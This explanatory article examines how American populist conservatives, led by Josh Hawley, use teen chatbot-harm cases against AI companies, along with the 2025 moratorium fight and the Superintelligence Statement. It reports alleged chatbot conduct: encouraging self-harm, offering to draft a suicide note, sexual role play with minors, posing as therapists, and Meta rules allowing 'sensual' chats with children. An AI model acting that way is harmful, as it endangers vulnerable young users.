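# Chatbot harms to children and the American populist right's case against AI

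## Who are the populist conservatives opposing AI, and which child-harm cases do they cite?

The populist right consists of American conservatives who put workers, family and nation ahead of free markets and distrust large corporations. Since 2025, several of its best-known politicians and broadcasters have campaigned against the companies that build AI. Their complaints cover jobs, corporate power, human dignity and superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and the campaign's most persistent advocate in Congress, starts his case with teenagers who died or came to harm after long conversations with chatbots.

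### A split in Trump's coalition

President Donald Trump's coalition also includes the tech right, a group of technology investors, executives and officials who want AI built fast and regulated lightly. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the journalist Nicky Woolf places Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel in this camp, with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as their ally in Congress. The nationalists who formed Trump's original base oppose them. AI has widened the rift between the two sides but did not create it, since they also quarrel over visas for foreign engineers.

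Both camps gathered in Washington on 4 September 2025. *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion piece in the Christian magazine WORLD, describes a dinner where two dozen technology leaders joined the president and Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked him for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation". Earlier that day, a few blocks away, Hawley had told the National Conservatism Conference that AI "threatens the common man's liberty". The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) reports that speakers on technology at previous conferences in the series had mostly talked about censorship, economic concentration and culture.

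The two camps' main legal dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Cruz argues that fifty different state regimes could stifle the industry. But many of the rules meant to protect children from chatbots are state laws, and a federal override that didn't replace them would eliminate those protections. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf she opposed the 2025 moratorium for that reason, referring to a proposed ten-year bar on state AI regulation that the Senate stripped from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

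Hawley's platform is the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chairs. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, reaches the movement's base through his *War Room* podcast. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* describes him as an economic nationalist who calls the technology billionaires around Trump "broligarchs" and wants the president to use his power against them. Hawley trusts juries more. Joe Allen, who works on *War Room*, writes against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of body and mind. He told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors".

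Glenn Beck is a talk-radio host who founded the conservative media outlet TheBlaze. Marjorie Taylor Greene represented a Georgia district in the House until she resigned in January 2026. Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, sits on Hawley's subcommittee. Ron DeSantis is the governor of Florida, the home state of the first boy whose death drew wide attention to chatbot harms to children.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

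That boy, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or another personal relationship. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the Democratic senator Edward Markey cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teens had tried an AI companion.

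Part of the Setzer case rests on the chat record. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, quoted from it under oath at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). In the last exchange she quoted, the character asked Sewell to come home to her, and Garcia found him minutes later. She said she learned of other messages from those minutes only through her lawsuit, so the public has not seen the full record.

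Garcia filed that suit in October 2024 against Character.AI's parent company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which the two founders had rejoined. She also told the senators that the company had designed its bots to seem human to keep children engaged, and that the bots drew her son into sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists. When he wrote about suicide, she said, the platform had no means of alerting an adult. Complete logs could settle most questions about what the bots wrote, but the suit's claim that the bots caused his death would be harder to settle.

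Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties then settled, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), so no jury ruled on causation. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned a court-supervised sale, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company had also struggled to bring in revenue, so the families' lawsuits are at most part of the explanation.

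### Adam Raine and OpenAI

The second case concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant rather than a companion. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August for wrongful death, negligence and defective product design.

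Their complaint draws on Adam's chat logs and on scores from OpenAI's moderation software. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and the number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded his age. But the software gave the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, a self-harm risk score of zero. These figures come from records that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected, but if they are right, OpenAI's systems had flagged the danger for months without ending the conversations.

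Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also claims that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm to hold users' attention. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, days before launching the model Adam used, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and to stay in the conversation. In February 2025, the complaint alleges, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care. It says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. OpenAI publishes its specifications for how models should behave, so outsiders can check the wording, but the motive is the plaintiffs' inference. A wish to avoid abandoning people in distress would produce similar wording, and the complaint acknowledges that the new rules told the model not to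 encourage or enable self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use by talking to ChatGPT in the way it was built to talk.

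The two sides' numbers do not contradict each other. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and also do what the Raines say it did, which includes offering to draft a suicide note and discouraging their son from letting his family see a warning sign. The two sides dispute how much those replies mattered to a boy who was already at risk.

No answer looks close. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine suit to eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. Six months later, the new judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

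Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families, announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. That same week, eight state attorneys general, all Republicans except Arizona's, sued OpenAI separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of advertising a harmful product as safe, and focus on what it told parents. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

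### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The third case has the strongest documentary evidence and does not centre on a particular child. On 14 August 2025 Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could write on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules permitted a bot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, and The Decoder (2025) notes that one acceptable example described an eight-year-old as a "work of art". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

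Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. It later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm. The document therefore shows, without relying on a plaintiff's word, what the rules allowed and that senior staff had approved them. It does not show how often Meta's bots actually had such conversations with children.

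The document also raised the question of whether chatbots are covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision of US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed by a Facebook user can generally sue that user but not Facebook. A chatbot's replies, however, are written by the company's own software. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that there is a difference between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. If courts accept this distinction, AI companies will lose a defence that has protected social media firms for decades.

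### Hawley's investigation and the September hearing

The day after the Reuters report, Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Zuckerberg that his subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He asked Meta to provide, by 19 September, every draft of the standards, the internal risk reviews and incident reports, and records showing who had changed the rules and why. These records could show whether the rules led to real conversations with children.

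Three days before that deadline, on 16 September 2025, Hawley held a hearing on chatbots and children. Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified. So did Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. Hawley said he had asked Zuckerberg to come or send someone, and that no company had accepted its invitation.

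Doe's account was new to the public. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he had panic attacks and paranoia, lost 20 pounds and cut himself in front of his family. She found conversations in which bots encouraged him to hurt himself and called killing his parents an understandable response to screen-time limits. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified. She had sued, and she said the company had forced the case into private arbitration by citing a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100.

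Matthew Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had encouraged his son's suicide. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, all five witnesses called for some form of safety testing and possibly for age checks. Doe asked for regulation that would let the industry continue, comparing such safeguards to seat belts, which had made cars safer without stopping innovation.

Hawley was harsher, opening with a one-word explanation of the companies' conduct, "profit", and closing by saying that they "cannot be trusted with this power", according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025). As evidence of motive, he cited two Meta whistleblowers who had testified the week before that the company knew its platforms harmed children and had suppressed studies showing it. Their testimony about Meta is little evidence of what OpenAI or Character.AI knew. He also overstated his case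 by saying the companies were doing "nothing" about the harm, since Meta had already withdrawn the passages in its rules and OpenAI had published planned improvements on the day the Raines sued.

In response to the testimony, Hawley said every victim and every victim's parent should be able to sue, because companies would not change until they had to face a jury. His office's account of the hearing names one of his bills for this purpose, which covers firms that host child sexual abuse material. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted a broader right to sue AI companies for harms their systems cause, and compared the fight to his own long campaign against tobacco. The following month, Hawley went beyond lawsuits and proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

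## How does the argument get from harmed children to a case against AI as a whole?

Josh Hawley set out his case against AI in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025. The speech is mainly about transhumanism and barely depends on harm to children, although he gave it three weeks after the Meta revelations and twelve days before the parents testified. Child safety comes near the end, as a priority for regulation. The argument that starts from a teenager's death and extends to the whole industry came later, mostly in 2026.

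### The speech of 4 September 2025

Hawley opened with the epic of Gilgamesh, in which a Mesopotamian king seeks out a plant that restores youth, then loses it to a serpent. He drew the lesson that people are "creatures, not deities", and that their dignity is bound up with their frailty. He said Silicon Valley's leaders had not learned this. He argued that money alone could not explain their fervour for AI, and that many of them quietly believed it would "reinvent human existence". He traced that belief to the eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that man would one day "transcend himself".

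In the middle of the speech, Hawley argued that transhumanism denies the common man's worth because it sets out to overcome whatever is common, including farmers and construction workers who live by their bodies. He also argued that AI threatens the common man's liberty because it extends a twenty-year transfer of power "from us to them". Turning to jobs, he named 3.5 million truckers, then factory, fast-food and bank workers, and cited an unnamed chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He saw this leading to "a caste system of a new and cruel type".

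He then made four proposals:

1. Guarantee every American the right to pursue a vocation, and reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, entering into contracts and advising on critical medical treatment.
2. Give people property rights in their data, and repeal Section 230 in full so that they can sue.
3. Make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and have the government inspect frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.
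4. Leave the states free to regulate while Congress makes up its mind.

Hawley discussed chatbots under the third proposal, where he said protecting children "should be our lodestar" when it comes to guardrails. He gave the subject two paragraphs, about 120 words in a speech of more than 2,000, covering Meta's rules, Adam Raine's death, technical standards and age verification. Elsewhere he mentioned harm to children only in passing, in two complaints about addictive devices and a warning that the 2025 moratorium could have thrown out child online safety laws. His argument about Huxley, truckers and data does not depend on the two chatbot paragraphs.

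Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) valued the passage enough to reprint both paragraphs in full in its release, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*. Child protection was the only one of his proposals that the release quoted.

### Before and after the speech

Senator Josh Hawley had connected chatbots with suicide before the cases that made the subject famous. In January 2024, nine months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, he asked at a Senate hearing why the largest technology companies should be "insulated from accountability" when their products encouraged people to break up their marriages and kill themselves. He wanted "parents and others" to have their day in court (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2024, *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*). He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection, and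 Ted Cruz had blocked it the month before. At that stage the complaint was about immunity from lawsuits, and it covered adults as much as children.

Hawley says in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* that meeting the parents hardened his view. But when the magazine Compact asked him in February 2026 for the greatest risks from AI, he answered that workers would lose their jobs, and with them the independence that citizenship requires. Later he described a ban on companion chatbots for minors as the "lower hanging fruit", where agreement should be easiest, and called the moral case for it simple.

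In June 2026 Senator Josh Hawley made the case against AI three times within a week. At a gala held by American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, he warned that AI left to itself would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He told Republicans to choose between being the party of the boardroom and the party of "the covenant", his term for a founding moral commitment to the worker, the family and the poor. In the extracts his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), children appear only in a closing list, between families and labour.

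In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, an essay for the religious journal First Things, Hawley (2026) traces the covenant to the Puritans who sailed on the Arbella in 1630. He calls AI "only the proving ground" and the covenant "the heart of the matter". His proposed remedies also include a child-safety bill, the GUARD Act, according to Engineering Ethics Blog's *The GUARD Act and Recovering Covenant Economics* (2026).

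The third text, Hawley's (2026) opinion piece for The Free Press, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, is the first to connect harm to children with the case against AI as a whole. Hawley calls a child's bedroom the technology's "most dangerous frontier" and tells Adam Raine's story. He blames the pursuit of profit through engagement, says that companies will change only if the law forces them to, and concludes that the question of "who gets to set the rules" underlies every fight over AI.

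### The argument in three steps

Taken with his other speeches, the opinion piece yields an argument like this:

1. AI companies have put profit ahead of children's safety.
2. The same companies, under the same incentives, are deciding what AI will do to jobs, to personal data and to the more powerful systems still to come.
3. Such companies do not restrain themselves, so legislatures and courts have to compel them.

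Meta's rules are the best evidence for the charge that companies put profit before children, because Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine. Hawley adds that Meta allowed the "sensual" conversations "to promote engagement". That may well be true, but it is his inference. The rules, as Reuters described them, show only what Meta permitted.

Hawley's accounts of the Raine case have shifted. In September 2025 he called Adam "a troubled teenager". In the Compact interview he said that Adam had no earlier mental health issues and that the chatbot had "introduced him to the concept of self-harm". Hawley stated this as fact, though OpenAI disputes it in court and no judge or jury has decided it. By June 2026 he was attributing at least part of the story to the parents' allegations.

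The charge of greed is also very general. Hawley made it against "mega corporations" as a class when he spoke to the Teamsters union that same month (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2026, *Hawley Addresses Teamsters Convention*). The chatbot cases give it a specific mechanism, since a product built to hold attention may also hold the attention of a suicidal child. A court wouldn't need to accept the charge of greed to hold a company liable, because carelessness could be enough.

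The argument is weakest in its claim that the same companies and the same incentives are behind both chatbots and the rest of AI. The claim about companies is partly right, since OpenAI and Meta build both consumer chatbots and frontier systems, although Character.AI was a much smaller business. The incentives differ more than Hawley acknowledges. The maker of a companion app gains when a lonely teenager keeps typing, while a firm that sells automation gains when an employer needs fewer staff. Both want profit, but nobody can use evidence about the app to work out how many truckers will lose their jobs.

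Doubt about the companies' candour does carry over from child safety to the wider case against AI. Meta approved its chatbot rules internally and withdrew the worst passages only after a reporter asked about them. That is a fair reason to want inspectors inside frontier AI companies and public reports on layoffs, as Hawley proposes, though it doesn't help predict what the inspectors would find.

Hawley takes his forecasts about work from executives he distrusts. In September 2025 he said that mass unemployment is what "the tech titans openly tell us", and the prediction he cited matches one by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), by Jon Stokes, a co-founder of an AI start-up, points out that such predictions also serve as a pitch to investors, since a company able to replace most workers would have the entire labour market to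 sell to. Stokes thought it very unlikely that AI would take all the jobs within three to five years. But his own firm had stopped hiring junior programmers because AI did their work, and the tools have improved a good deal since he wrote. Hiring and wage figures, rather than chat logs, could settle the question.

Loss of control is also a separate issue. If the Raines' account of the chats is accurate, ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's rule against encouraging self-harm, which would be a modest example of a developer failing to control its product. Showing that a far more capable system could escape human control would require evidence about how such systems behave.

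"Tech companies won't change unless the law forces them to change," Hawley wrote in June. But four months earlier he had told Compact that a major AI company announced after his September hearing that it would voluntarily block minors from its chatbots, which he called "terrific". Meta also retreated before any new law. Both companies were under pressure from reporters, senators and families with lawyers, so the record supports a weaker claim, that companies change when someone exposes them. Hawley could fairly reply that a voluntary promise can lapse once the attention moves on.

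He also favors regulation less than the 2025 speech suggests. In the same interview he said he opposed heavy-handed regulation because regulators can never keep up with a complex society. That view fits his preference for lawsuits, but it is harder to reconcile with a rule that only humans may drive trucks.

The child cases support the right to sue more than Hawley's other remedies, because the families have identifiable injuries. The cases of Sewell Setzer and Jane Doe's son also support age limits on companion chatbots. Adam Raine's case supports those limits less, because ChatGPT is a general assistant, although Hawley told Raine's story to Compact as the reason for a companion ban.

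### The religious case

Hawley's faith connects harm to children with a case against AI as a whole, which his argument about profit does not. He told Compact that people are limited, and that their limits are why they marry, make friends and spend years raising children. A technology that promised to remove all frailty would also remove the need for other people. In the same interview he called Mark Zuckerberg's ambition to replace real friendship with AI "a terrible idea". Hawley doesn't link these two points explicitly, but together they suggest that a child loses something with an AI companion even when nobody is physically harmed, because it offers the feeling of friendship without another person who has needs of their own.

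Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who also attacked transhumanism at the 2025 conference, makes a clearer distinction. She told Stokes that she welcomes AI as a tool but objects to it as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. That distinction would rule out a chatbot companion for a 13-year-old but allow a program that reads medical scans.

Others on the religious right object to AI's place in creation more than to its uses. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Not all believers are hostile to AI. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly". Religious arguments will persuade people who share their premises, but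 they are not evidence for the factual claim that AI companies are pursuing a transhumanist plan.

### Bannon and Allen start elsewhere

Steve Bannon's argument begins with superintelligence and who governs the country. On his podcast in 2025, he said that "the most irresponsible people" were building AI in pursuit of eternal life, money and power, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). That December he told Stokes that AI was "the central issue of our time", and asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". He added that nobody could reverse the change once it happened. His case is also nationalist. Closing the September 2025 conference, he questioned whether Silicon Valley's engineers were even dedicated to the United States, and said he did not want them making decisions for Americans.

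Bannon's religious language is stronger than Hawley's. He considers transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, and Joe Allen, his long-time colleague on *War Room*, told Salon that Bannon probably means this more literally than Allen would. His line about "summoning the demon" comes from Elon Musk, who said it about AI in 2014. Bannon and Musk have been fighting for influence over Trump, and Salon suggests that AI may be part of that fight.

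Children harmed by chatbots play little part in Bannon's argument. He mentions none in these remarks, and his objections would still apply if every chatbot were perfectly safe for a 14-year-old, because they depend on how powerful AI becomes and who controls it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money, though he also said that human-level AI might arrive sooner than he had once expected. Bannon was still making his case in September 2026, when *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that he and the left-wing senator agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly.

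Allen stands between Bannon and Hawley. His main complaint is also religious. He told several hundred parishioners at a Baptist church that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with the "religion of AI", according to a CNN report carried by KION. But he regularly brings up children. He warned Woolf against handing "their children's minds to tech oligarchs for development". Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reports that he said "we see the kids being deranged by these technologies" while debating the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale in September 2026. Humans First, a group he helps to organise, has publicised an audience member's fear of "subtle grooming" by AI, Spitfire News reports. Allen treats children as early evidence of what AI does to human minds in general, while Hawley uses them mainly as evidence about the companies. Allen's claim is much broader, and a few lawsuits cannot establish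 that AI is deranging a whole generation.

### Is transhumanism a convenient enemy?

Some of the sharpest criticism of Hawley's speech came from his own side. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, published later that month, calls transhumanism "a fringe notion" that conservatives have adopted because they miss having communism to fight. It argues that the word is too broad because it covers both eccentric millionaires trying to live forever and technological growth in general. It says Hawley "needs a terrifying enemy to sell his version of populism", which it regards as a way of covertly advancing policies that labour unions want.

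The speech is vulnerable on this point. The only transhumanist Hawley names is Huxley, writing in 1957. Hawley also said that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". The companies therefore can't rebut the claim by denying that they are transhumanists, but their ideology becomes almost irrelevant to the argument. If the effects on workers are what count, evidence of those effects would be enough to make the case.

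The critics' account of the movement also has a gap. The article says that Trump's base cares about immigration and "wokeness", not AI, but in a Pew survey cited by Salon, 56 percent of Republicans worried that AI regulation would not go far enough. The survey doesn't measure views on transhumanism, but it suggests that Hawley is answering a concern his voters already have.

The American Conservative agrees with Hawley on child protection and data security, saying that "no sensible American" would be upset by what he proposed. It disagrees with him mainly about automation. It argues for using robots to pick fruit and build houses so that the country needs fewer migrants, and it warns that China will not slow down. Hawley answers that work gives a person independence and a place in the community, which cheaper fruit does not replace. A reader can accept everything he says about Adam Raine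 and still side with his critics about automation.

### Is it another moral panic?

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that every new technology prompts a reflex to "protect the children". She says legislators are now reusing flawed social media rules for chatbots. She warns against "moral panic" and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

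The comparison with social media may help Ambrose less than she expects. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a woman who blamed them for her addiction. Hawley called the verdict "a huge deal" in Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"*. One verdict doesn't prove that the wider alarm over social media was justified, but it makes that alarm a poor example of a baseless panic. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events "establish a clear need" for effective chatbot rules, but disagrees about what kind of rules are needed.

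Her warning applies more strongly to claims about scale. Hawley told Axios that "the widespread nature of this" was part of what convinced him. Lawsuits and hearings collect the worst outcomes, so they cannot show how common those outcomes are. If most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, as the Common Sense Media survey found, some who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it contributed. To find out whether chatbots contribute, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar teenagers who don't use them, preferably with access to the companies' records of conversations about self-harm.

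## What did populist conservatives and AI safety advocates do together?

In June 2025, populist conservatives and AI safety advocates both wanted the 2025 moratorium removed from President Trump's budget bill. AI safety advocates are the groups and researchers who seek limits on advanced AI because of large-scale risks. The senator whose change of mind decided the outcome cared most about child protection. Child protection hardly came up four months later, when Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck joined a call to prohibit superintelligence.

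### A clause in a 940-page bill

The moratorium began as a proposal by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. House Republicans wrote it into the budget bill as a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and it attracted little opposition before the House passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, but on 3 June she announced that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium intact. The Republican majority in the House was so narrow that losing her vote could have endangered the whole bill, as Nguyen points out in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

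Republicans wanted to pass the bill with a simple majority, which Senate rules allowed only if each provision affected the budget. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a $500 million AI fund would have to give up regulating the technology for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. If she was right, few states could have afforded to refuse.

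Josh Hawley went on Bannon's podcast in the last week of June and promised to get the clause removed. He had been one of the first senators to say it should be removed, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

### Children or states' rights?

Texas state senator Angela Paxton made both arguments. In a letter to Cruz and his fellow Texas senator John Cornyn, quoted by The Dallas Express (2025), she wrote that the clause would make the state's work on privacy, discrimination and preventing child pornography "moot". She also accused Congress of "trampling on states rights". Texas had just passed a law that prohibits, among other things, using AI to encourage self-harm. She told Woolf that the legislature had finished its session and would not meet again for two years. The word "moot" was more accurate for the House's ban than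 for Cruz's version, which would have let Texas keep its laws if it went without the money.

The Republican governors argued mainly for states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 others told congressional leaders on 27 June that they shared Trump's vision of American AI dominance but could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". They mentioned children once, when describing an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images. Greene had also called the provision a violation of states' rights.

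Bereaved parents argued that the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation would endanger children. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter from Megan Garcia warning that companies would be free to launch products that "sexually groom children and encourage suicide". Religious conservative media gave a similar warning. The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025) said the moratorium would leave state prosecutors helpless to protect children from an industry tied to several suicides.

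Three advocacy groups tried to persuade Republicans in different ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied members of Congress, arguing that the clause could violate states' rights and weaken consumer protection. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made an economic argument that would have appealed to Bannon. He said earlier laws that put innovation first, such as free-trade agreements, "had consequences for the American people". Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI prepared advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind viewers that prominent conservatives, including Cruz, had once publicly worried about superhuman AI "going rogue".

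Those advertisements are the clearest sign that fear of superhuman AI played any part in the campaign. The other two groups made arguments that a governor or a union official could have made.

### Thirty-six hours in the Senate

Marsha Blackburn had been the clause's loudest Republican critic, but on Sunday 29 June she made a deal with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. The second exemption mattered to Tennessee's musicians. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said she looked forward to working with Cruz on passing the Kids Online Safety Act, her long-standing bill to protect minors online.

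The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. More than 130 organisations, including Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation, put the objection to senators on Monday. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduces their argument that states wrote many of these laws specifically to deal with AI and algorithms, so the laws burden AI systems by design and would fail the test.

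Bannon became involved at 8 a.m. the same day, when Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with access to Trump's staff, called him and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. They spent much of the day attacking the deal as an "AI amnesty", and Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had. Two hours later she confirmed it, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and at 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the provision.

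Davis had meanwhile been urging the White House to stay out of it. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but the president made no public statement. After 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted against removing it.

The vote was closer than the final count suggests. According to Nguyen, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky joined the Democrats to make it 50–50, and Susan Collins of Maine then broke the tie. Most of the other Republicans changed sides only after the clause was lost. Blackburn's reasons matter so much because the real margin was a vote or two.

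Bannon's part in Blackburn's decision is disputed. Her office denied that he had persuaded her, and an analysis for IAPP suggests that the letter from the 130 organisations prompted her reversal. But Jason Van Beek, then chief government affairs officer at the Future of Life Institute, said events had happened basically as Bannon and Davis described them. The accounts are compatible, because the lawyers could have given Blackburn a reason to leave the deal while Bannon made it safer for her to leave.

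Either way, states' rights alone can't explain what she did, because she had been willing to suspend most state AI laws for five years while she believed the ones protecting children and musicians were safe. States' rights mattered more to the governors and Greene. Hostility to Big Tech also helped, and Thierer himself told the Associated Press that it was "the differentiating factor" (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

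Blackburn's reversal also broke an agreement with the chairman whose help she wanted for the Kids Online Safety Act, and people close to the talks told Axios (2025) that the bill might now be harder to pass.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, launched the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

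The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves almost everything else open, including who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would recognise a system close to superintelligence, and how much agreement would count as consensus. That probably made the statement easier to sign, but it also means signatories could want quite different laws.

The statement's short introduction lists as dangers economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and potentially human extinction. It does not list harm to children. The prohibition would not have applied to the chatbots that Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine used, since neither was anywhere near superintelligence. In the signatories' comments that the institute published with the statement, only the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt mentioned children, asking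 whether AI needed to "groom our kids".

Bannon and Beck signed the call for a prohibition, as did Beall of the AI Policy Network and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early supporter of Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names neither Hawley nor Joe Allen, but it lists only a few dozen of the signatories. Hawley probably didn't sign, since the institute boasted of seven former members of Congress in its newsletter and would hardly have left out a sitting senator. It is less clear whether Allen signed.

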